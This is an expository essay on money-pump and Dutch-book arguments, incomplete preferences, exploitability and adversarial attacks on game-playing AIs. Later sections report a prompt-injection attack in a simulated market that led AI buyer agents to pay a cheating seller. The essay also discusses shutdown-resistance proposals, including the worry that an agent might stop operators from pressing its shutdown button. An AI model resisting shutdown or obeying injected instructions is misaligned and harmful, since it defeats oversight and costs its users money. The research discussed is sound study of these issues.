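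Gustafsson replies that foresight prevents this. Suppose rationality required the person to accept every offer. They would foresee this at the start and know that accepting the first offer leads to a loss of £1, while refusing it costs nothing. So they should refuse it, which contradicts the supposition. Rationality therefore cannot require accepting every offer, but the argument leaves open when to stop, and Gustafsson only sketches an answer.

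Wherever the person stops, they could have had at least £1 more by stopping later. Every plan that stops at some point is therefore strictly dominated, and even a sensible person must miss a sure gain. If missing a sure gain were enough to show that preferences are irrational, it would be irrational to prefer more money to less. This is why Gustafsson insists on the narrower fault of paying for what one could have kept.

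### Safety without consistency

Agents can also avoid money pumps while keeping their unusual preferences. The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a policy, self-regulation, of avoiding if possible any option that might lead to a result the agent would not have chosen from the full list. In the upfront pump, the full list is A, A minus a penny, B and C. The drinker can rule out A minus a penny because they prefer A both to it and to B, the only cup it beats. So they refuse the first offer and end up with one of the three cups without paying anything or giving up their cyclic preferences.

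Gustafsson objects that the backward-induction argument still applies to this drinker and implies that they should have paid. Ahmed replies that the drinker avoids exploitation even if this proves them irrational. Gustafsson considers that irrelevant because he is asking whether the preferences are rational, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what losses the preferences will cause. Gustafsson also built a more elaborate pump against self-regulation. It uses gambles to ensure that the drinker would rule out both of the results they can expect at the first offer, so the policy gives them no way to avoid paying.

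In 2001, the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and asked how much consistency it requires. They proved that behavior can violate all the standard consistency conditions and still be invulnerable, even if it must also satisfy a further requirement called maximal opportunism. To derive a complete and transitive ranking that explains the agent's choices, they had to combine maximal opportunism with two more conditions. That combination also implies the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to independence. Invulnerability to money pumps therefore does not by itself imply that an agent's choices follow any ranking, let alone that they maximize expected utility.

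## Incomplete preferences: losses that are permitted but not forced

The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences pays the waiter because, given what they foresee, their preferences require it. An agent with a preferential gap can also pay for something it could have kept for free, but its preferences don't require it to.

### Telling a gap from indifference

As with the apple and the orange, we can distinguish a gap from indifference by adding a little money to one option. Thornley's example is someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and who still has none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they had to choose, they would pick one, perhaps at random, but they would still have the gap.

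The dollar test can mislead. Suppose someone prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but is indifferent between the album and either of them. Their preferences have no gap here, because indifference counts as a comparison, but they violate transitivity. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact conditions under which this test and its variants reveal incompleteness. They suggest that the test raises a problem for rational choice only if the person's preferences are complete.

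Having a gap in one's preferences is also different from never having compared the options. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, so someone can have complete preferences without storing a ranking of everything, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum.

Preference gaps may be common in people. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, rejects completeness both as a standard of rationality and as a description of human psychology. It uses incomplete preferences to explain several well-known oddities in how people choose.

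### The simplest pump

Suppose the egg's owner has a gap between the egg and the album, and between the egg minus a dollar and the album. A dealer offers the album for the egg. If the owner accepts, the dealer will offer the egg back for the album and a dollar. The owner knows all this from the start.

| Plan | Final holding |
|---|---|
| Keep the egg | Egg |
| Take the album and keep it | Album |
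| Take the album, then swap back | Egg minus $1 |

Swapping the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, is a dominated plan, since keeping the egg would have left the owner a dollar richer. The owner might still do it, because they have no preference between accepting and refusing either offer. If they were indifferent between the egg and the album, they would prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, and would refuse to swap back.

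This pump is non-forcing because the owner's preferences permit each step but do not require all of them. It establishes less than the forcing pump against the coffee drinker, and we can see how much less by separating three claims about an agent that faces a pump.

| Claim | Owner with a gap | Drinker with cyclic preferences | Expected-utility maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will end up worse off than it could have been | No | Yes, if it looks ahead and ignores past offers | No |
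| It may end up worse off | Yes, unless it follows some further rule | Yes | No |
| A dominated plan is open to it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last claim is no objection to incomplete preferences, because anyone who can give away a dollar for nothing has a dominated plan available. Whether someone with incomplete preferences may lose the dollar depends on how they choose when they have no preference. If they toss a fair coin at each offer, they lose it one time in four.

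### Thornley's policy

Thornley proposed that such agents never choose an option that is strictly worse than one they previously turned down. The owner can give up the egg for the album, but will not then accept the egg minus a dollar, because they have already turned down the egg.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to choose against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what offers it will get, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy could conflict with its preferences if the agent prefers B to C but the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. By transitivity, C is then also worse than A. Turning down A could therefore only have led to something worse, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken A and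 avoided the conflict. For example, if A is the egg, B the egg minus $1 and C the egg minus $2, the owner would have kept the egg.

The policy can fail if the owner doesn't foresee the offers. Suppose the owner takes the album, expecting to keep it, and the dealer unexpectedly makes them exchange it for either the egg minus $1 or the egg minus $2. Both are worse than the egg they turned down, so they cannot follow the policy. Thornley would blame this loss on the owner's ignorance of the offers, not on their preferences.

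### What Petersen proved

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen developed a similar rule and proved several theorems about it. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if it also avoids losses that its preferences merely permit and never passes up a sure gain.

Under this rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first finds the plans still open to it that are acceptable by its current preferences. It then removes any plan that was strictly worse, at an earlier point, than another plan it could have followed. When the owner is holding the album, their current preferences permit both keeping it and swapping back. But at the start, swapping twice was worse than keeping the egg, so the rule excludes swapping back.

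Petersen replaces transitivity with a weaker condition, that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. Given this condition:

- If outcomes are certain, no forcing pump works on the agent, even if it considers one offer at a time.
- If the agent looks ahead and follows Dynamic Strong Maximality, it never carries out a plan that another available plan strictly dominates.
- The protection extends to decisions that involve chance. An agent that makes a fresh plan at each step needs one more condition, that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. An agent that reasons backward from its later choices does not need this condition.

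The theorems show that agents with gaps can avoid every dominated plan without choosing against a preference. They cover decision problems with finitely many steps, and Petersen assumes that agents have exact credences. They don't establish whether a given agent will follow a rule that avoids dominated plans in this way. *Theory and Decision* has accepted a paper by Petersen on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*.

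Petersen's rule is stronger than Thornley's policy as worded because it requires the agent not to miss sure gains. Suppose the dealer offers the egg's owner the album in exchange for the egg, and will then trade back the egg and a dollar for the album. An owner who refuses the first swap misses a free dollar. Thornley's policy allows this refusal because the owner has not previously turned anything down, but Petersen's rule forbids it because ending with the egg and a dollar is better than keeping just the egg.

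This case also helps to explain Thornley's disagreement with the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell. Wentworth had once argued that an agent that never trades anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy, need not be making a mistake. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue instead that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy. Thornley replied that they consider only agents that refuse a trade unless it is an improvement by all of the agent's standards. Such an agent is safe from the simplest pump but misses the free dollar. So their conclusion holds for that rule, but not for every rule that an agent with incomplete preferences could use.

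### Is a permitted loss already a defect?

Gustafsson thinks the owner's preferences are irrational even if the owner never loses the dollar. The argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* starts from the two swaps taken together, in which the owner knowingly pays for something they could have kept. Gustafsson holds that if a series of choices is irrational but the agent's credences and preferences are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational by itself.

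He argues that the second swap cannot be the irrational one. By then the owner can no longer have the egg for free, so its loss is a sunk cost, and they have no preference between the two things they can still have. The first swap must therefore be irrational, and it is irrational even if the owner keeps the album, because the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the agent does later.

Gustafsson derives a rule of precaution from this. An agent should not give up an option for the chance to choose again if it might then permissibly end up with a soured version of that option and could not end up with anything it prefers to that option. An owner who follows this rule keeps the egg, so the simplest pump fails. But the dealer can use the owner's caution to build a forcing pump. The owner starts with the egg, and the dealer makes up to four offers, stopping when the owner accepts one.

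| Offer | Accepting gives | Refusing might lead to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: swap the egg for the album minus $1 | Album minus $1 | Egg | Either |
| Third: swap the egg for the album | Album | Egg, or album minus $1 | Accept, as a precaution |
| Second: pay $2 to keep the egg | Egg minus $2 | Album | Either |
| First: pay $1 to keep the egg | Egg minus $1 | Egg minus $2, or album | Accept, as a precaution |

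The owner pays a dollar at once, although they could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers. The pump assumes that a small deduction from either item doesn't create a preference between them, so the owner also has no preference between the egg and the album minus a dollar.

An owner who follows Petersen's rule does not pay. They refuse the first two offers, then either take the album at the third or keep the egg to the end. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required people to stick to their plans whenever they had no preference for deviating, but he rejects that requirement. Suppose the owner planned to keep the egg and has reached the fourth offer. They originally ruled out ending with the album minus a dollar because they could have had the album without losing the dollar. That is no longer possible, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking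 the album minus a dollar now.

He may be right that this choice is not irrational, but the owner isn't obliged to make it. Someone who is certain they will keep the album has little reason to avoid the first swap in the simplest pump. Gustafsson considers a person who is certain how they will break ties, and replies that his argument for precaution doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do. That makes the rule more demanding but hardly more plausible, since a precaution is meant to guard against something that might happen.

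The dispute also affects the case against ambiguity aversion. Elga and Gustafsson's money pump works only on agents with complete preferences. For theories that represent ambiguity aversion with incomplete preferences, Elga and Gustafsson refer to Gustafsson's arguments for completeness. If those arguments establish only that a loss is permitted, an agent that follows maximality or E-admissibility can be ambiguity-averse and still avoid paying.

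### Gaps and gambles

Gaps in preference also cause difficulties when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a fair coin has determined which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. Whichever way the coin landed, the chooser has no preference between the boxes' contents. Yet each box offers an even chance of the egg or the album, and the left box also contains a dollar.

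*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) discusses the principle of stochastic dominance for agents of this kind. Under this principle, the chooser should take the left box because it offers better prizes with the same probabilities. But the right box is not dominated state by state, because in each state it holds a different prize that the chooser does not consider worse than the one in the left box.

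A further problem arises in the standard model of incomplete preferences, in which an agent has several utility functions and prefers one gamble to another only if all of them rank it higher. Suppose an owner judges things by beauty and sentiment. The egg scores 4 for beauty and 0 for sentiment, the album scores 0 and 4, and a watch scores 1 on each. A coin toss between the egg and the album averages 2 on both scales, so the owner prefers the toss to the watch. But they prefer neither the egg nor the album to the watch.

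*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this kind of conflict is general. Preferences that are incomplete over a rich enough range of options cannot satisfy both independence and "negative dominance". Negative dominance is the principle that one gamble is preferable to another only if some possible result of the first is preferable to some possible result of the second.

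The example also contains a non-forcing pump. The owner pays a dollar to exchange the watch for the toss. After learning which prize they have won, they have no preference between it and the watch, so they may swap it for the watch and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley's policy forbids that swap, because the owner has already turned down the chance to keep the watch without paying the dollar.

### Does the agent act as if its preferences were complete?

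After giving up the egg for the album, an owner who follows Thornley's policy will refuse to take back the egg minus a dollar, just as someone who preferred the album would. If avoiding losses makes an agent behave as if its preferences had become complete, the completeness argument might succeed as a prediction of behavior even if it fails as a claim about what the agent prefers. Bales suspects that it does succeed for modeling how an AI system behaves, but mentions this in a footnote without arguing for it.

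Thornley replies that the policy makes an agent's preferences complete in effect only once the agent has turned down enough options. For every pair of options with a gap between them, the agent must have turned down something strictly better than one of the two. That could take a very long time, or never happen.

If we observe only one run of an agent's choices, they will always fit some complete ranking, provided that the agent foresees every offer and avoids dominated plans, and that outcomes are certain. The agent preferred none of the other outcomes it could have had to the one it ended up with, so we can describe it as liking that outcome best.

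We can detect the gap if the owner doesn't expect the offers. Suppose the owner chooses the egg over the album, later trades the egg for the album, and then refuses to trade the album for the egg plus a dollar. The first two choices rule out a strict preference either way, and an indifferent owner would have taken the dollar. Detection is harder when we cannot set the agent's options. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that, in that case, testing whether someone's choices fit an incomplete preference is computationally hard.

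In the earlier example of the two weather tickets, an agent that follows maximality may take £0.45 in cash instead of either ticket, even though no single credence in rain makes the cash the best option.

In a discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that the choice of plan does not reveal such preferences. An agent choosing among the egg, the egg plus a dollar and the album might pick the album the first time and the egg plus a dollar the next. Both points seem correct, since Wentworth's is about what the agent will do once it has a plan and Petersen's is about what we can predict before it has one.

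Petersen also studied whether repeated choices gradually remove an agent's freedom to pick either option in a preferential gap, an effect known in this debate as trammelling. Unexpected offers don't reduce this freedom if they contain only outcomes the agent was already considering, but they can if they contain new outcomes.

Petersen proved a limit on this loss for problems without chance events, assuming that the outcomes fall into separate classes and that two outcomes are comparable if and only if they are in the same class. The agent then always remains free to choose among the best outcomes of each class.

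The egg and the album don't meet that condition. Adding a million dollars to the egg would presumably make it comparable with the album. The egg plus a million is also comparable with the egg alone, but the egg alone is not comparable with the album. Petersen's limit therefore applies to gaps that no payment can close, and human gaps are rarely like that.

### Building gaps on purpose

Thornley has proposed deliberately giving AI agents gaps of this kind so that they do not resist being shut down. Such an agent would have preferences between two courses of events if shutdown came at the same time in both, but would lack a preference if it came at different times. It would then see nothing to gain from making an early shutdown more or less likely.

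Wentworth worried that the agent might settle at the start on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen agreed that gaps in the agent's preferences alone would not prevent this, and said that Thornley's proposal adds requirements on how the agent chooses.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train agents to have gaps. They trained simple agents to collect coins in a simulated grid, and reduced the reward when an agent kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length at random while still collecting coins effectively within each run. An indifferent agent may also choose at random, so random choice is not enough to establish a gap. To distinguish a gap from indifference, we have to add coins to one of the runs and see whether the agent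 still chooses each of them some of the time.

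## Exploitation: when someone else gains from the loss

The egg's owner can lose a dollar only to a dealer who has found the long-lost wedding album, knows roughly what the owner will accept for it, and decides which offer comes next. Someone can have badly disordered preferences and never meet such a dealer. For exploitation to occur, the agent must have a defect, and another party must stand to gain from it, know enough about the agent to choose the right offers, hold the goods, and be able to make the offers.

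The dean in *Money-Pump Arguments* meets all of these conditions. He profits from every swap, controls the three job contracts, has learned what the candidate prefers, and chooses which contract to offer next.

Some exploiters need to know less than others. A dean who didn't know the candidate's preferences could offer each contract in turn and see which swaps the candidate accepts, since he loses nothing if the candidate refuses. A bookmaker facing the 0.6/0.6 agent can't experiment as safely, because taking the wrong side of both bets means a sure loss.

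### What the exploiter may know

Gustafsson's condition is that an exploiter may not rely on facts the agent doesn't know. The dean may therefore rely on the candidate's preferences, since the candidate knows them too, but not on the fact that the department offering one of the contracts is about to close, which the candidate doesn't know about.

This condition can fail even when the extra knowledge is about the agent's own mind. Suppose an agent's credence in rain is 0.6, but it is sure that its credence is 0.5. A bookmaker who knows the actual credence can sell the agent a losing bet on it. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller, 2022) reports Christensen's view that such bets do not make a true Dutch book, because the bookmaker has ordinary factual knowledge that the agent lacks.

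Real exploiters usually know more than the people they exploit. Suppose a used car is worth £4,000 if it is sound and £1,000 if it is faulty, and a buyer thinks the two equally likely. The car's expected value to the buyer is £2,500, and the buyer pays £2,400. If the dealer knows which cars are faulty and sells only those at that price, the buyer loses £1,400 every time. The buyer's credences obey the probability axioms and the purchase maximizes expected utility, but the buyer overlooked what the dealer knew.

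### Predictable play

An exploiter can also profit without any inside information about the next event. Suppose someone plays rock-paper-scissors for £1 a round and chooses at random, with rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, and so gains

½ × £1 − ¼ × £1 = £0.25

a round on average. The opponent needs to know the player's habits, but not the next throw.

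This is not a sure loss, because the player wins whenever scissors comes up. The player's strategy isn't dominated either:

| Strategy | Average against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock ½, paper ¼, scissors ¼ | 0 | −£0.25 | +£0.25 |
| Each one third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | −£1 | +£1 |

Every row sums to zero, as it would for any other mixture. A strategy that does better against one throw must therefore do worse against another, so no strategy dominates any other. The player's credences may also be faultless. Someone who thinks the opponent equally likely to throw rock, paper or scissors expects every strategy to break even, and has no reason to avoid this one.

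Game theorists measure this weakness by a strategy's exploitability. For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, define it as how much more the best possible reply earns than the value of the game, which is the average result a player can guarantee against any opponent. The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero, so exploitability is £0.25 for the first strategy in the table, zero for the even mixture and £1 for constant rock.

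People are exploitable in this sense. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) mentions an online program that predicts people's rock-paper-scissors throws from their past ones. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

In larger games nobody can compute the best reply, so researchers train an opponent to beat one fixed player and record how well it does. The result is a lower bound, because a better opponent might win more. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies this method to Solly, an AI player of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a small three-player version, the trained opponents earned an average reward of about 1.0 a round against a copy of Solly from early in training, and less against later copies.

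### A seller who predicts the buyer

Some expected-utility maximizers lose to anyone who can predict their choices. According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge each act by what the act would cause, and treat anything the act cannot affect as settled. According to its main rival, evidential decision theory, the agent should judge each act by what the agent would expect on learning that it had chosen that act. The two theories therefore weight utilities by different probabilities.

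Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller with two closed boxes, priced at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and both parties believe her predictions are right three times in four. Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money only one time in four. On average the buyer makes

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

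An evidential decision theorist declines the offer, but a causal decision theorist buys a box because the contents are already fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be the causal decision theorist's credences that the seller predicted box 1 and box 2, and p₀ its credence that she predicted no purchase. Its credence that box 1 contains money is then p₀ + p₂, and for box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. The buyer therefore values that box, which would contain $3, at $1.50 or more, and pays $1 for it. Once it has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

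The buyer doesn't face a sure loss, and abstaining doesn't dominate buying, because the buyer gains $2 one time in four. A second version does produce a sure loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, offers on Monday to cancel the sale for $0.20, and otherwise offers the boxes on Tuesday. The causal decision theorist can foresee that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so on Monday it pays to prevent its own later choice, as in the upfront money pump. Refusing both offers would have cost nothing, so it has carried out a strictly dominated plan.

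The seller seems to violate Gustafsson's condition, because she knows something about what the buyer will choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that an outside predictor could fill the boxes and give them to a seller who never looks inside. The seller then knows no more than the buyer and still profits.

The predictions don't need to be very accurate. If they are right 55% of the time, the predictor can put $2.10 in each box instead of $3. The more promising box still looks worth at least $1.05 to the buyer, but the box the buyer takes is worth only 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95, on average.

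A buyer who chose by tossing a coin that nobody could predict would avoid the loss, finding $3 half the time and making $0.50 a round on average. But a buyer who follows causal decision theory never prefers tossing a coin to taking the box that looks better. At most, this buyer may toss a coin when the boxes look equally good, and a seller who can see the coin could respond by emptying both boxes.

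Defenders of causal decision theory can also say that an agent may reasonably evaluate a choice differently on Monday and on Tuesday. They say this about Newcomb's problem, a related puzzle in which someone fills a box according to a prediction of the agent's choice, because the agent can influence what goes into the box only before the prediction is made. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the agent's influence doesn't change in this way between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. This is a strong reply to the claim that the Monday payment is harmless, but it leaves open what a causal decision theorist should do instead.

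One possible repair is to let the buyer consider several probability distributions instead of one, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. If it judges each purchase by its lowest expected value across these distributions, as Γ-maximin does, it buys neither box. Γ-maximin violates the independence axiom of expected utility, but here it protects the buyer from a seller who profits from an agent that obeys all the axioms.

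### Exploiting a group

In Christensen's comparison, a bookmaker can profit from a couple who disagree. If one has a credence of 0.6 in rain and the other 0.4, the bookmaker sells the first a ticket that pays £1 if it rains for £0.60, buys the same ticket from the second for £0.40, and makes £0.20 whether or not it rains. Miller calls this a double agent Dutch book, and notes that if the two share their finances, the bookmaker's sure gain is a sure loss for both of them.

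*Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) extends the idea to people playing a game against each other. In one of the paper's examples, each player picks one of three moves without seeing the other's. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
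| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Suppose the row player plays Top because they expect the column player to play Right, and the column player plays Left because they expect the row player to play Top. Each makes the best move given what they expect, so neither is incoherent as an individual.

An outside observer offers side bets. A player who chooses Top presumably prefers its payoff to Middle's or Bottom's, and so should accept a bet that pays Top's payoff minus the other move's. The observer makes two such bets with any player who avoids their middle move, one for each move they passed over. If the result is Top and Left, the row player got 0 but would have got 5 from Middle and 7 from Bottom, and so pays the observer 5 + 7 = 12. The column player got 7 but would have got 5 or 0 from the other two moves, and so receives 2 + 7 = 9, which leaves the observer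 with 3.

She also wins 3 in the other three corners of the table, and 1 if exactly one player makes the middle move. If both do, there are no bets. She never loses, and she only needs to know the payoffs. The column player in the example is 9 ahead on the bets, so the sure loss is the two players' combined loss.

Nau and McCardle call an outcome jointly coherent if nobody can use side bets to win money from the players in that outcome without risking a loss in another. Here the only jointly coherent outcome is Middle and Center. They prove that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a way of drawing joint moves at random and telling each player only their own move, such that no player expects to gain by disobeying. A traffic light is an example, because a driver who sees red expects the cross traffic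 to have green and does better to stop.

The proof doesn't require the players to have exact credences, but it does assume that they should avoid a loss as a group. Players with opposed interests may not care about that. The row player who loses 12 has no reason to take comfort in the column player's gain of 9, or to blame the loss on anything except a wrong guess.

### When a reasoner cannot know all of logic

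Every reasoner with limited time is open to a Dutch book. The probability axioms require an agent to be as sure of every theorem of arithmetic as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, however long the theorem's shortest proof is. Someone who has proved a theorem can therefore take money from someone who is still unsure of it, by betting on it at the odds the unsure person considers fair.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard that such a reasoner can meet. Each day, the reasoner posts a price for every statement in a formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if true and nothing otherwise, and traders may buy or sell shares at these prices. A separate process gradually publishes proofs. On any day, we can value a trader's holdings in each world that the published proofs have not yet ruled out.

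A trader *exploits* the reasoner if these values, taken over all days and all the worlds still open on each day, are bounded below but not above. The trader's possible losses are then limited, while its possible gains are not.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's worst position is on day 9, when it has spent $4.50 on shares that might be worthless. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1, and the trader gains another $0.50 each day without end.

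A Dutch book guarantees a loss from the moment the agent accepts the bets, whereas this trader runs a limited risk at first. A Dutch book can also consist of a single small loss, which does not count as exploitation here. Suppose the reasoner prices both a statement and its negation at $0.60 for its first thousand days and then corrects itself. A trader who sells one share of each every day makes a sure $200 in total, but has not exploited the reasoner in this sense because the profit stops growing.

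The logical induction criterion requires that no *efficient* trader exploit the reasoner. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this criterion.

The reasoner can avoid exploitation because the traders' computing power is limited. A trader with unlimited computing power could buy theorems long before their proofs appeared, and no program could price them all correctly, because no program can decide every statement of arithmetic. Efficient traders are programs that the reasoner can list and simulate. Each day it takes more of them into account, combines their orders, and looks for prices at which the combination has nothing to gain by trading. Such prices exist because the definition requires a trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. For example, a trader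 that would buy at $0.40 and sell at $0.60 must do neither at some price in between.

The reasoner must therefore do more computing than the traders it guards against, and a trader with even more computing power might exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the reasoner's prices approach coherent probabilities in the limit, but on any particular day it may still be open to a Dutch book. They give only poor bounds on how quickly the prices converge, and they describe the algorithm as impractical.

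### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go programs have lost to opponents much weaker than the ones a logical inductor can resist. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and can capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, by training other programs solely to beat it. These adversaries could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. During games, they could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

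Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack. The researchers then trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and captured the whole ring. This adversary took less than 14% of KataGo's training computing power and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

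Both adversaries beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern because an adversary that beat everyone would just be a better Go player. Human experts have also learned the ring attack and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the improved networks:

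| KataGo network | Attack | Positions KataGo searches per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 | New attack using a rule against repeated positions | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Modified ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

By their estimate, KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move.

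They also tried nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against KataGo. The final version of KataGo defended well against the earlier attacks, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% as much compute still beat it in 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Using a different type of neural network did not help either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that meets only opponents that play as it does may never learn to handle rings.

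Go programs still seemed to have this weakness in 2026. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie told viewers of an August livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be hopeless at Go and playing chaotic moves that the programs follow until their position collapses. People can supposedly win this way even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Ke said they win by finding a bug rather than by being stronger. His account fits the experiments, but it is a player's description, not a measured win rate.

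KataGo can also lose to good play with a handicap, without its opponent needing to find a blind spot. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that in the deciding game he avoided fights, secured territory and won by 11.5 points. He had five hours for his moves, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each.

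In the ring attacks, KataGo plays weakly and loses because it misjudges certain positions. Its preferences are not cyclic, since it always prefers winning to losing, and nobody gives it false information, since it can see the whole board. Its misjudgments are logical errors in a sense, because the rules of Go determine who would win from any position with perfect play. But checking its estimates against the probability axioms would not reveal them. A program that gives itself a 0.99 chance of winning and a 0.01 chance of losing is coherent about the result, even if it is about to lose.

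The problem also occurs outside Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar test on the fighting game Street Fighter. A trained exploiter won more than half its fights against agents from every training method in the comparison, including methods designed for two-player games. Most of the two-player methods did produce agents that were harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player setting. Human players could also beat the agents fairly consistently with what was again weak play, staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

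### Shops and markets

AI agents that handle money can lose it in more familiar ways. In Project Vend (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. Employees persuaded it to give them discount codes and some free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost because it had quoted prices without checking. It also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells for $15, so it missed a profit, though nobody else gained from the mistake.

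Most of these losses came from poor bargaining and from failing to look up costs. Its discount policy came closest to showing inconsistent preferences. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Even so, customers could get discounts just by asking, without leading it around a cycle of trades.

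Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) is a simulated market in which AI agents shop for customers and other agents sell for businesses. The researchers let some sellers cheat, using methods from fake credentials to prompt injection (hiding instructions to the buyer's model inside a sales message). Under prompt injection, agents running on GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the cheating seller, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. The losses from cheating came from false information and from agents obeying a stranger's instructions. The models also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones. This is weak play again, since an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still overpay if it never looks at the second offer.

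## How large the losses are in people and in AI models

The loss from a Dutch book depends on the size of the bets. A bookmaker who takes £0.20 from the 0.6/0.6 agent can take £20 by selling it a hundred tickets of each kind. The bookmaker can also take £20 from an agent with credences of 0.501 and 0.501, by selling it ten thousand of each. So the existence of a Dutch book shows that an agent's credences are incoherent, but not whether the incoherence is serious. To compare agents, we have to divide the loss by something that grows with the bets.

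### Dividing by the stakes

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed several divisors. Two of them add up what one side could lose on each bet taken singly. A neutral one, which Konek uses in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, is the total face value of the tickets. The 0.6/0.6 agent pays £1.20 for two £1 tickets and loses £0.20, which gives three different rates:

| Divide the £0.20 loss by… | Amount | Rate of loss |
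|---|---|---|
| what the agent could lose on each ticket, added up | £1.20 | 0.17 |
| what the bookmaker could lose on each ticket, added up | £0.80 | 0.25 |
| the face value of the tickets | £2.00 | 0.10 |

An agent's degree of incoherence is then the highest rate that any book against it can reach.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) explain in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that the face-value rate also equals the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones, measured as the largest change to any single credence. For example, the nearest coherent credences to 0.6 and 0.6 are 0.5 and 0.5, so the distance is 0.10.

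If some coherent credences differ from the agent's prices by at most d on every proposition, then by those credences every £1 ticket is worth within £d of its price. A bettor's average profit, calculated with the same credences, is therefore at most £d per pound of face value, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit. The rest of the proof uses the minimax theorem from game theory to show that, when d is the smallest such distance, some book guarantees a profit of £d per pound of face value.

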